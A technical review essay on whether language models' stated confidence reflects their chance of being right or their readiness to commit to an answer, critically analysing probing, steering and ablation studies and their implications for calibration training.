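A large gap can also arise because ratings predict correctness poorly, even if they predict abstention little better than log-probabilities do. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, the AUROC for abstention was 0.79 for category ratings and 0.77 for log-probability confidence. Their gaps differed mostly because the ratings predicted correctness worse (0.56 against 0.62).

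Kumaran repeated the test on four models that reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-Oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. They answered SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA-hard (difficult graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. For example, GPT-Oss-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it gave nearly every answer the same rating. Log-probability confidence was available in seven combinations, with a median gap of about −0.03.

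### How a threshold alone can produce the gap

A signal that measures only the chance of being right can also have a positive gap, as Kumaran acknowledges. Suppose a model gives 40 answers and has a perfectly calibrated internal confidence in each. It could abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%, or it could abstain at random with a probability of one minus its confidence.

| Internal confidence | Answers | Right | Abstentions with a strict threshold | Abstentions with the random rule |
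|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The 20 right and 20 wrong answers make 400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 260 pairs and ties in 80, so the AUROC for correctness is $(260 + 40)/400 = 0.75$. With the strict threshold, every answer the model commits to has a higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1 and the gap is 0.25. With the random rule, the abstentions have the same distribution across confidence levels as the wrong answers, so the gap is zero.

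The signal is the same in both cases and contains only the chance of being right. A gap of 0.16 could therefore arise even if the model only estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with a threshold. The near-zero gap for log-probability confidence could likewise arise because the decision depends only loosely on that signal.

### Removing what the two signals share

Kumaran tries to rule out this explanation by comparing two accounts of stated confidence. In the first account, it is the model's evidence that the answer is right plus some noise. In the second, it is that evidence plus a separate component for the decision, which is unrelated to correctness. He uses log-probability confidence to stand in for the evidence and fits

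$$S = \alpha + \beta L + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is stated confidence, $L$ is log-probability confidence and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that $L$ can't account for. If the first account is right, the remainder is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the second is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

Kumaran used regression to remove from the category ratings whatever log-probability confidence could account for. Across the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. This fits the view that stated confidence tracks willingness to commit to an answer. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from log-probability confidence whatever stated confidence could account for. That remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

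The argument only works if the noise in the rating plays no part in the decision. Suppose a model's evidence gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being right, but the model misjudges the first as 60% and the second as 40%. It reports those numbers, stands by the first answer and withholds the second. Subtracting the 50% supported by the evidence leaves +10 and −10 points. These remainders predict the decision perfectly but contain no information about which answer is right. A model that misjudges its chance of being right and acts on that estimate would therefore produce the same results as a model with a separate readiness to commit.

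Kumaran illustrates the first account with a model that commits when its stated confidence, including the noise, exceeds a threshold, so the noise should predict abstention under that account too. He accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence, so the disagreement may partly be about what to call an unreliable self-evaluation that guides behaviour.

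Kumaran also reports that the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several combinations, and takes this as further evidence against the first account. But tied ratings can cause an AUROC below 0.5. When two answers have the same rating, subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence leaves the less probable answer with the larger remainder.

Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to 292 of 296 answers on MMLU-Pro, an extreme case that Kumaran flags as degenerate. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, and the remainder had 0.215, close to the 0.20 it would have if it exactly reversed the log-probability ranking. The category ratings also have many ties, so their figures for correctness may be too low. Ties lower the remainder's AUROC for abstention too, because models tend to withhold less probable answers, so ties can't explain why the remainder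 predicted abstention.

A regression that predicts correctness from all the signals together avoids this problem. In the non-reasoning models, log-probability confidence on its own contributed 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while the category ratings contributed at most 13%. The ratings added little information about correctness beyond the log-probabilities.

### Log-probabilities as a measure of evidence

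The variance-removal argument also depends on log-probability confidence being a good measure of the evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with tasks in which they controlled the evidence. In one task, they gave image-capable models pairs of patches and asked which patch in each pair had more contrast. The smaller the difference in contrast, the weaker the evidence. They then calculated the difference between the logits of the two answers, $LD = \ell_A - \ell_B$.

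Their ideal observer works like Fleming and Daw's first-order decider. It gets a noisy reading $d$ of the evidence's true strength $\Delta$, chooses A when $d$ is positive, and is more confident the further $d$ is from zero. Suppose A is correct and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the evidence is weak, at $\Delta = 0.5$, the average distance of $d$ from zero is about 1.01 on right answers and 0.64 on wrong ones. When it is strong, at $\Delta = 2$, the distances are 2.06 and 0.37. Stronger evidence makes the observer more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, because noise that pushes $d$ below zero despite strong evidence usually pushes it only slightly below. A score can tend to be higher for right answers without showing this pattern.

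A language model has no noise of this kind, since it computes the same logits every time it is given the same image. The researchers instead varied irrelevant details of the images, such as the positions of objects, while keeping the strength of the evidence fixed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit difference showed the predicted pattern on all three visual tasks. On the contrast task, its size rose with the strength of the evidence when the answer was right (a slope of +8.08) and fell when the answer was wrong (−1.11). Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with larger logit differences were still more often right.

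The result held in three non-reasoning models and one reasoning model, and in a task that tested memory. When the models could abstain, they mostly withheld answers with small logit differences, which raised accuracy on the rest to almost 100%. In complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the distinctive pattern disappeared. These results support using log-probabilities to measure evidence in simple tasks, but give weaker support for using them with SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, where no experimenter controls how much evidence the model has.

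Log-probability confidence is a much worse measure in reasoning models, because they have usually settled on an answer before they output it. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut each model's reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for its current answer and used the probabilities at that point. The models already gave their preferred option an average probability above 0.99. In four of the seven combinations where he could compare the two signals, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence.

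On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen's log-probability confidence in reasoning mode had an AUROC of 0.54 for correctness and 0.51 for abstention. Its gap was near zero because it barely predicted either one. Removing such a weak signal hardly changes the ratings, so it is unsurprising that the remainder kept a median of about 87% of their power to predict abstention. The experiments on reasoning models therefore show that the gap is widespread, but they can't establish whether the ratings reflect a separate readiness to commit or an estimate of correctness that the model compares with a threshold.

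The reasoning models were also shown their own reasoning again, both when they rated their answers and when they decided whether to stand by them. Any doubt written in that reasoning could have affected both the ratings and the decisions, which would make the ratings predict the decisions even if no internal state connected them.

### What the post-answer state contains

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's hidden states at the post-answer position, using 2,000 SimpleQA questions, to test whether the same pattern exists inside the model. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain, although the model had not yet seen the prompt asking for that decision.

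| Model | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision | Cosine similarity of the probes' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.95 | −0.025 |

In Gemma 4, a predictor that combined both kinds of stated confidence with log-probability confidence predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probe did. It reached only about 0.82 when predicting the later decision to abstain. The post-answer state therefore contains information about abstention that the ratings and log-probabilities do not contain.

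The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 exists partly because Gemma's later decision is easier to predict than whether its answer is right. Gemma always output its most probable option, so its decision depended only on the text and the model's weights, and a probe could in principle predict it perfectly. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts the model may never have learned. The comparison shows that the state is more informative about the model's behaviour than about the world, but the same would be true of a model that sincerely estimated its accuracy and had poor knowledge.

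The nearly perpendicular directions are also less striking than they look. Gemma 4's abstention rates for right and wrong answers differed by less than three percentage points on these questions, so the two probes were trained on almost unrelated labels, and we would expect their directions to be nearly perpendicular. Gemma 3's rates differed by 13 points, which makes its result somewhat more informative.

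Gemma 4's hidden states formed two clusters along the direction of the decision probe. The smaller contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that the state contains a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain. But the post-answer position comes before the decision prompt, so its state is the same whatever that prompt says. When he removed the warning about being safe, Gemma 4 abstained on only 3.3% of the same questions, so it must have stood by more than three quarters of the answers in the smaller cluster. The state must therefore contain something that affects the decision rather than the finished decision, and the wording of the later prompt determines how much doubt is enough for the model to abstain. This is close to the two-stage account, which has a stored confidence and a threshold that the prompt can change.

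### The signal before the answer

As a comparison, Kumaran trained the same probes on the last token of the question, before the model had seen the answer options.

| Position in Gemma 4 31B | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Post-answer position | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Most of the information about the later decision therefore appears after the question. The model could register an unfamiliar name by the end of the question, so this counts against the idea that recognising the subject is enough to determine abstention. Familiarity could still play some part, given the 0.68.

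Kumaran infers that the signal emerges largely after the model commits to its answer. However, the model also reads the options between the two positions being compared, and seeing four unfamiliar names might make it doubtful before it chooses one. The last token before the answer would be a better comparison, because by then the model has read the options but has not answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that the state at that position in Gemma 3 27B predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after they controlled for both measures of confidence. Their abstention task was different, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.94, but it suggests that some of the signal forms before the answer.

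### Steering along the part specific to stated confidence

For the causal test, Kumaran built two steering vectors from Gemma 4's post-answer states. The stated-confidence vector was the average state for the 100 answers with the highest ratings minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. The log-probability vector was the same difference, with answers ranked by log-probability confidence. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 at layers 31 to 40, so they partly overlapped. Kumaran removed the log-probability direction from the stated-confidence vector. At those similarities, this takes away 12% to 23% of the vector's squared length.

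He then added the resulting vector to the hidden state at the last token of the decision prompt, scaled to 12% of that state's length. He tested this on 200 questions that he had not used to build the vectors. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount. The corresponding vector for log-probability confidence also changed abstention. Kumaran concludes that the part of the direction specific to stated confidence affects the decision by itself.

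He attributes the smaller effect of high-confidence steering to the low abstention rate, which left little room for a reduction. That is plausible, but on 200 questions an abstention rate of 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small reduction is hard to distinguish from chance. Kumaran also compared the steered model with the unsteered one, but not with a model steered by random vectors. If a model abstains only 15% of the time, a vector that merely disrupts its choice between answering and abstaining will tend to raise abstention towards 50%. A rise in abstention under low-confidence steering is therefore weaker evidence without an equally clear fall under high-confidence steering.

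Gemma 4 is also the only model in which Kumaran tried this. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where the probe best predicted abstention, and he judged that too little would remain after removing the overlap. Gemma 3's internal states therefore change in mostly the same way from low to high ratings as from low to high log-probabilities, which makes it harder to argue that its stated confidence draws on a distinct commitment signal.

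### Bets, searches and challenges from users

If stated confidence reflects a general readiness to act on an answer, it should predict more than one kind of decision. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the models' actions often conflicted with their confidence.

In one experiment, the models estimated the probability of future events and then bet up to $100 against market odds. A model that gives an event a 40% chance should bet on it when the market price implies 25%. Nearly all the models bet on the right side in a practice round with a fair coin. On the forecasting questions, every model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT models often bet against their estimates on most questions. The experiment tests Kumaran's view only indirectly,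 because the estimates concerned future events rather than answers the models had already given.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They should have searched more often when they were less confident. They usually did, but the relationship was far from perfect, and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relationship with its searches. This is consistent with Kumaran's account, because a model decides whether to search before it answers, when the evaluation at the post-answer position does not yet exist. If that account is right, stated confidence should be a good guide to whether a model will stand by an answer it has given, but a poor guide to whether it will search before answering.

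Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models' stated confidence hardly changed. If stated confidence tracked willingness to commit, it should have fallen as the stakes rose, whereas an estimate of correctness should have stayed the same. But the models' abstention rates hardly changed either, so their willingness to commit may not have fallen. A sharper test would use the warning about being safe from Kumaran's decision prompts. The warning raised GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 34.6% to 72.2%, but he never included it in the prompt that asked for a rating. If it also lowered the ratings, that would favour the commitment view, although a model might lower its rating because it takes the warning as evidence that its answer is wrong.

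Pal and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing whether models stand by their answers. The researchers recorded whether each model kept its answer after the user said it was wrong. Models were moderately more likely to keep answers in which they had more confidence, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. But the researchers measured confidence in this experiment only from token probabilities and repeated sampling, so the results don't show whether stated confidence predicts which answers models keep.

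## What steering and ablation experiments can and cannot prove

Most of the experiments behind the five views intervene in a model and then draw conclusions about what it does when nobody intervenes. The reasoning usually has three steps:

1. Hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers differ along some direction.
2. Adding that direction makes the model's words more confident, and subtracting it makes them less confident.
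3. The model therefore uses that direction when it expresses confidence.

Step 1 is a claim about decoding, step 2 about control and step 3 about reliance. Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two.

### Why decoding does not show use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested how much step 1 can show. They studied whether BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, uses properties such as a word's part of speech. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

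Similarly, in Gemma 3 27B, probes could decode confidence from the token after the post-answer position, but steering there had no effect.

Miao and Ungar came close to an amnesic test. They removed ten accuracy directions from stored hidden states, which reduced the accuracy probe's R² to about zero, so those directions held nearly everything the probe could find. But they then measured the effect on another probe. To learn whether the model uses its accuracy signal, they would have had to run it without those directions and check whether its stated confidence changed.

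### Vectors that write the words directly

Step 2 can succeed in a model whose ratings have nothing to do with its uncertainty. The last step of a transformer computes the logit of each token as $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is that token's row in the output matrix (this leaves out a normalisation step). Take the direction $v = w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}}$, where "high" and "low" are the first tokens of two ratings. Adding $\alpha v$ to the final hidden state changes the gap between their logits by

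$$\Delta(z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}}) = \alpha\, v \cdot (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}}) = \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Even a model that chose its ratings at random would therefore become "more confident" under this steering.

Step 1 doesn't exclude such directions, because researchers often sort their examples by the model's own output. If one group contains questions the model rated "Almost certain" and the other contains questions it rated "No chance", the difference between the groups' hidden states includes whatever made the model output those words. Near the end of the network, at the last token before the rating, much of that difference may only reflect which word the model is about to output.

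Miao and Ungar's steering is open to this objection because they steered while the model was generating its number, at layer 21 in Qwen, 24 in Llama and 27 in Mistral, with vectors from examples sorted by stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues have a better defence because they also steered at the post-answer position, where the next token is not a rating. In his abstention experiment, Kumaran built the vector from hidden states that followed an answer and applied it where the model had to output A or B, so the vector can't have been a direction for writing those letters.

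### Pushes beyond the natural range

If the added vector is too large, steering can also change a rating through a direction that has no effect on it without steering. Suppose $x$ is the hidden state's position along a direction, and some later component raises the rating by $\max(0, x - 10)$ points. On ordinary questions $x$ stays between −2 and 2, so the component does nothing. If a researcher adds 15, $x$ ends up between 13 and 17, and the rating rises by 3 to 7 points.

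Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues checked for this using two measures. The first was cosine similarity, which fell below the natural range at the stronger setting. The second was the ratio between the lengths of altered and unaltered states. Across ordinary questions, the ratio between two states' lengths mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.10, and steering kept it between 0.91 and 1.10 at the post-answer position. Patching and mean ablation stayed within the natural range on both measures.

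Both measures, however, describe the whole vector. Two states of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.998, the lower end of the natural range, are $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.998)} \approx 0.063$ of their length apart. The weaker steering vector was 6% of the state's length, so it moved the state about as far as the distance between the states for two fairly dissimilar questions. But the difference between two questions is spread over many directions, while steering moves the state in only one. A difference of length 6 spread evenly over 900 dimensions is only 0.2 in each, compared with 6 in the steered direction. Real states vary more along some directions than others, and they probably vary a lot along a confidence direction, so the true ratio would be less extreme than 30 to 1. Measuring $x$ on ordinary questions would show directly whether the steered value falls within their range.

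Knowing the natural spread of $x$ would also show how much the direction matters. Let $b$ be the change in the rating per unit of steering, $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of $x$ across ordinary questions, and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of the ratings. If the effect is linear and the other influences on the rating are unrelated to $x$, then

$$\text{share of variation in ratings due to } x \approx \left(\frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

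Suppose one standard deviation of $x$ moves the rating by 4 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The direction then accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings. Steering by ten standard deviations would still shift the average rating by 40 points, which would look like strong evidence in a graph.

Most of the studies report steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, which is not enough for this calculation. Zhao and colleagues come closer to natural units. Their vector is the average change in a component's output caused by replacing the model's answer, and they subtract at most one full copy of it.

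### What ablation adds

Ablation tests reliance more directly than steering because it removes a signal the model normally has. The result depends on what replaces that signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues replaced the post-answer state with an average of high- and low-confidence states. They argue that this average carries no information, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre".

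This argument is in tension with their steering experiment, which assumes that confidence increases steadily along a direction. If it does, the average of equal numbers of high- and low-confidence states lies near the middle and should encode medium confidence. Ablation should then lower high ratings and raise low ones, whereas it should scramble the ratings if the average is uninformative. The researchers report how many ratings changed and how far the logits moved, but these measures don't distinguish the two outcomes.

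Zhao and colleagues' replacement is not neutral, because it is an average from prompts that sharply lowered the model's lean towards high ratings. Using it therefore resembles steering towards low confidence, and either should lower the average rating.

Comparing single and joint ablations can show how components are connected. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects if two components back each other up, and smaller if one feeds the other, because removing either breaks the same route. For Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA, the separate effects of Zhao and colleagues' ten components added up to about 20.3, while ablating all ten together lowered the lean towards high ratings by only 8.5. The components therefore overlap, as parts of one chain would.

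An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Several early MLPs in Llama 3.2 3B ranked in the top ten by attribution score but had no effect when Zhao and colleagues ablated them individually. The researchers infer that these MLPs only pass information along. However, they intervened only at the last token of the prompt, replacing each MLP's output with its output on a prompt that differs only in the answer. Very little information about the answer has reached the last token in the first few layers, so the two outputs are nearly identical there. The same MLPs could matter a great deal at the answer tokens.

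### Swaps and random directions

Swapping states between questions deals with the problem of size, since the model produced the inserted state itself. But the state comes from a different question, so inserting it could still disturb the model, and controls are needed to account for this. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used the same receiving questions for their same-confidence swaps as for the others, so any such disturbance should be about equal in both. The donor questions could still differ in difficulty, so a stricter version would pair donors that match in difficulty and log-probability confidence but received different ratings.

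Steering with a random vector is an informative control only if that vector could plausibly change the model's confidence rating. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector may point mostly along directions to which the later layers barely respond, so it can have little effect even if many meaningful directions would change the rating. Researchers could get a stricter control by building a vector with the same procedure as the confidence vector, but assigning the questions to the two groups at random. The resulting vector reflects ordinary differences between questions, and they can scale it to the same length as the confidence vector.

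As a control, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered at other token positions. This leaves open whether pushing the post-answer state in an unrelated direction would also change the ratings, although the swaps between questions of similar confidence partly answer that.

### Changing the uncertainty at its source

Even in a well-controlled swap, the researcher inserts the signal. The strongest evidence would come from making the model itself less certain and tracing that change through to its wording.

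Suppose a user's question about BSkyB comes with a passage explaining that records of the launch date conflict. Adding the passage leaves the model's answer at 1996 but lowers its stated confidence from 95% to 60%, and the internal signal falls too. The researcher then runs the model with the passage but with the signal restored to its value from the run without it, and again without the passage but with the signal from the run that had it. $W(u, s)$ is the stated confidence when the prompt is $u$ and the signal has the value it takes under prompt $s$, where 0 is the prompt without the passage and 1 is the prompt with it.

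| Run | Rating if the passage acts only through the signal | Rating if it bypasses the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, $W(0,0)$ | 95% | 95% |
| Passage, $W(1,1)$ | 60% | 60% |
| Passage with the plain prompt's signal, $W(1,0)$ | 95% | 60% |
| Plain prompt with the passage's signal, $W(0,1)$ | 60% | 95% |

If restoring the signal brings the rating only partway back, to 88%, the signal accounts for 28 of the 35 lost points, or 80%. The rest may have come from the passage's wording, which could lead the model to give a cautious number without reducing its internal confidence in 1996.

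Existing experiments include parts of this design. Patching in Gemma began by changing the answer, but this made the answer unreadable rather than doubtful. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* controlled the strength of the evidence in its image tasks, but it studied the models' logits, not whether a change in evidence reaches the stated confidence through a stored signal. The mediation analysis by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues began with steering, which changes the signal artificially.

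### The main studies against these tests

The table shows which of these tests the main studies ran. A dash means the test was not part of a study's main experiments.

| Study | Ablation | Swapped states | Random control | Size of the steering vector | Change at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Partly disrupted ratings | Between questions, with same-confidence controls | Other positions, no random vectors | 6% or 15% of state length, with a range check | Corrupted the answer, then restored one state |
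| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | — | — | — | Up to 6% of state length | — |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Removing the direction cut abstention | — | Random features | About twice the state length | Compared known and unknown names |
| Ji and colleagues | — | — | Random vectors, which also reduced errors | Fixed strengths, chosen per model | — |
| Miao and Ungar | Of probe inputs only | — | — | 25% to 75% of state length | — |
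| Zhao and colleagues | Removed 74% to 79% of the lean towards high ratings | Between two answers to one question | — | At most one average difference between prompts | Replaced the answer |
| Kumaran | — | — | — | 12% of state length | — |

The evidence that models rely on their internal uncertainty is strongest for confidence ratings given after answering. Ablations changed those ratings in two sets of experiments, and the swaps in Gemma used internal states of natural size. For abstention, the best evidence is Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the model's weights, while the other results come mainly from steering and correlations. For hedging, the evidence shows that changing internal states can change whether a model hedges, but not that the model normally relies on its internal uncertainty to do so.

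Zhao and colleagues traced connections by replacing one answer with another, and cutting those connections removed most of the lean towards high ratings. This shows that the ratings rely on the components involved to respond to a change of answer. It doesn't show what information those components carry, which may or may not be uncertainty.

### Two probes for one quantity

The studies also disagree about whether a model's knowledge and its stated confidence involve one signal or two. Much of the evidence for two signals is geometric. If a probe for accuracy and a probe for stated confidence have nearly perpendicular weights, they seem to detect different things.

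A small example shows why this can be wrong. Let a quantity $s$ appear in two coordinates of the hidden state, each with its own noise:

$$h = s\,(1,1) + (n_1, n_2)$$

The best linear probe for $s$ trusts each coordinate in inverse proportion to its noise variance. One researcher fits a probe to data where the variances are 100 and 1, and another to data where they are 1 and 100. Their weights are proportional to

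$$w_A = (0.01,\ 1), \qquad w_B = (1,\ 0.01)$$

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{0.01 + 0.01}{0.01^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.02$$

The probes are almost perpendicular, but both measure the same $s$, which moves the hidden state along $(1,1)$ in both datasets. The noise could differ between the datasets because the prompts differ. A model would represent different additional information when asked for a solution than when asked only for a rating, and each probe would learn to put little weight on the coordinates where that information varies most.

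This affects Miao and Ungar's main comparison, because they fitted their two probes to states from different prompts.

Four further analyses can help to tell whether two probes read one quantity:

- **Comparing differences between averages.** In the example, subtracting the average state for low $s$ from the average for high $s$ gives a multiple of $(1,1)$ in both datasets, so the cosine similarity is 1.
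- **Comparing the probes' outputs on the same states.** If $s$ has a variance of 100, the outputs of the two probes on the first dataset have a correlation of 0.71, although their weights are nearly perpendicular.
- **Removing the direction along which the signal moves.** Removing $(1,1)$ leaves only $h_1 - h_2 = n_1 - n_2$, which contains no information about $s$, so both probes fail. Removing $w_A$ leaves roughly $h_1$, from which the second probe can still read $s$ almost perfectly on its own dataset. Removing the weights of one probe without harming the other is therefore weak evidence of separate signals.
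- **Fitting both probes to the same states.** The noise is then identical for both, so two probes for the same quantity should have the same weights.

Miao and Ungar answered much of this objection by extracting ten directions for each quantity from a shared set of hidden states. The average angle between the two sets of directions was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size. Predicting either quantity from the other's directions gave an R² of at most 0.056. This is good evidence that the two probes read mostly different information in these models.

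This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the paper compares only the average angle with the random sets, although the smallest angle between the sets was as low as 56.8° (a cosine similarity of 0.55). Second, the comparison may have left out some of the information about accuracy, because the accuracy directions' unique contribution to R² was 0.17 to 0.28, while the accuracy probe in the main experiment reached 0.55.

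### Two signals that look like one

Comparing differences between averages can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the hidden state contains two separate signals, $a$ and $b$, in perpendicular directions. Both have the same variance, and they have a correlation of $r$ across questions, perhaps because easy questions raise both. Questions with high $a$ then also tend to have high $b$. The difference between averages is proportional to $(1, r)$ when a researcher sorts questions by $a$, and to $(r, 1)$ when sorting by $b$, so

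$$\cos = \frac{2r}{1 + r^2}$$

Two separate signals with a correlation of 0.5 would give vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80, which is what Kumaran found in Gemma 3 between the vectors for stated confidence and log-probability confidence. The similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 he found in Gemma 4 would need a correlation of only about 0.18 to 0.26. Neither result can therefore show whether the model has one signal or two correlated ones.

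The formula also applies to the vector that Kumaran steered with after removing the log-probability direction. In the example with $r = 0.5$, removing $(0.5, 1)$ from $(1, 0.5)$ leaves $(0.6, -0.3)$. Steering along this vector raises $a$ but also lowers $b$, so the effect can't be attributed to $a$ alone. With $r = 0.2$, which is closer to Gemma 4, the remainder is about $(0.92, -0.18)$, so steering lowers $b$ less. Kumaran's decision not to try this in Gemma 3 was therefore sensible, and the problem still affects his Gemma 4 result, but to a lesser degree.

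Geometry alone is unlikely to settle whether accuracy and stated confidence share a signal, since both kinds of comparison depend on how the rest of the hidden state varies. Intervening on one and measuring the other would be more informative. If they share a signal, steering along the accuracy direction should change the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar computed an accuracy direction but steered only along the stated-confidence direction.

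### Differences between the settings

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for a link between the model's internal state after an answer and its confidence rating, while Miao and Ungar compared ratings with accuracy. Both could be right if a model stores and reports an evaluation of its answer that is a poor guide to accuracy. Other differences between the studies could also matter.

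| Study | When the model gave its rating | Models with internal experiments | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | After answering | Instruction-tuned, 7 to 27 billion parameters | The rating draws on a stored evaluation |
| Kumaran | After answering | Instruction-tuned, 27 and 31 billion | The stored state predicts the later decision much better than correctness |
| Zhao and colleagues | After answering | Instruction-tuned, 3 and 7 billion | Ratings and factual answers depend on mostly different components |
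| Miao and Ungar | Before answering, or without answering | Mostly base models, 7 to 8 billion | Directions for accuracy and ratings are nearly perpendicular |

The timing of the rating remains the most plausible explanation for the difference between Miao and Ungar's results and those of the Gemma experiments. Miao and Ungar also recorded hidden states at the last token the model generated, and reported that steering vectors from there were similar to those from the end of the prompt. But these vectors were for the stated number, so their similarity is little evidence of whether accuracy and confidence come closer together once the model has an answer to judge.

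Timing can't explain Zhao and colleagues' result, since their models rated answers they had already given. Their evidence for separation comes from comparing the circuit for ratings with the circuit for factual answers. The top ten components of each overlapped little, and the scores of the connections had a cosine similarity of only 0.004. Following earlier work by Carter Teplica and colleagues, they reason that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the components that support factual answers, so a faithful rating should depend on the same ones. However, one circuit produces a number and the other a word such as "architect", so the components closest to the output would differ even if both circuits began with the same information. This could explain some of the small overlap, since the rating circuit is concentrated in the middle and late layers.

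Instruction tuning is harder to assess because it varies together with timing. Steering vectors from Miao and Ungar's base models still worked in the tuned versions, but the transfer experiment didn't measure whether tuning strengthened the connection between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

The findings do not divide clearly by model size. Evidence for separation comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, in Kumaran's probes, from models with 27 and 31 billion. The stored evaluation appeared in both a 7-billion and a 27-billion model. All of these models are open-weight, and none is as large as the largest commercial models.

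The wording and length of the prompt can change a result within a single model. Cutting the final colon off from the post-answer position in Gemma mattered only with the short prompt, so testing only the long one could have suggested that the model never retrieves a stored evaluation. Zhao and colleagues used four wordings to ask Qwen2.5 3B for its confidence. Replacing its wrong answer with the true one lowered the lean towards high ratings by 10.63 when they asked how certain the model was, and by 3.35 when they asked how likely the answer was to be accurate. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same under the alternative wordings.

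A model's confidence ratings can also vary with the prompt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had Gemma rate the same answers under two prompts, one with the confidence instructions before the question and one with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If one model's ratings differ this much between prompts, directions that researchers extract from different prompts will probably differ too, even if the model has a single underlying signal.

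## What each view implies for training away overconfidence

An overconfident answer can have several causes, and training that corrects one may not correct the others. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1996 and states 95% confidence. It may be internally uncertain about the year but overstate its confidence on every answer. Developers then only need to correct how it converts uncertainty into a number. It may instead be uncertain but not use that uncertainty when it states its confidence, and developers then have to train it to do so. Or it may not be uncertain at all, because its training data gave the wrong year. In that case, training its confidence ratings can't warn the user about this answer.

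| What goes wrong | What to train | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow the internal signal but run too high | The conversion from signal to words, or the threshold for abstaining | Calibration error, with little change in AUROC |
| The signal exists but the words don't follow it | The connection from signal to words | AUROC, up to roughly that of a probe |
| Ratings track readiness to commit | Ratings against the true answers, and the decision to commit separately | AUROC for correctness |
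| The model has no signal for this kind of error | Its knowledge, or its use of outside sources | Nothing, if training only changes the words |

Gemma 3 27B's overconfidence seems to come mainly from biased ratings. In the experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as its log-probabilities did, so rescaling the ratings on held-out questions might be enough. Miao and Ungar describe an internal signal of uncertainty that the model's words don't reflect. On Kumaran's view, training a model to sound less sure risks making it more cautious without making its caution depend on whether it is right. His rating prompts already defined the scale as the chance that the answer is correct, so clearer instructions are unlikely to solve the problem.

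If abstention depends on recognising the subject, as Ferrando and colleagues argue, the choice of training questions matters most. Questions about invented people would teach a model to decline when a name is unfamiliar, which Claude 3.5 Haiku already did. They would not stop it from crediting Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. To prevent that, the training set needs questions about familiar people that the model can't answer.

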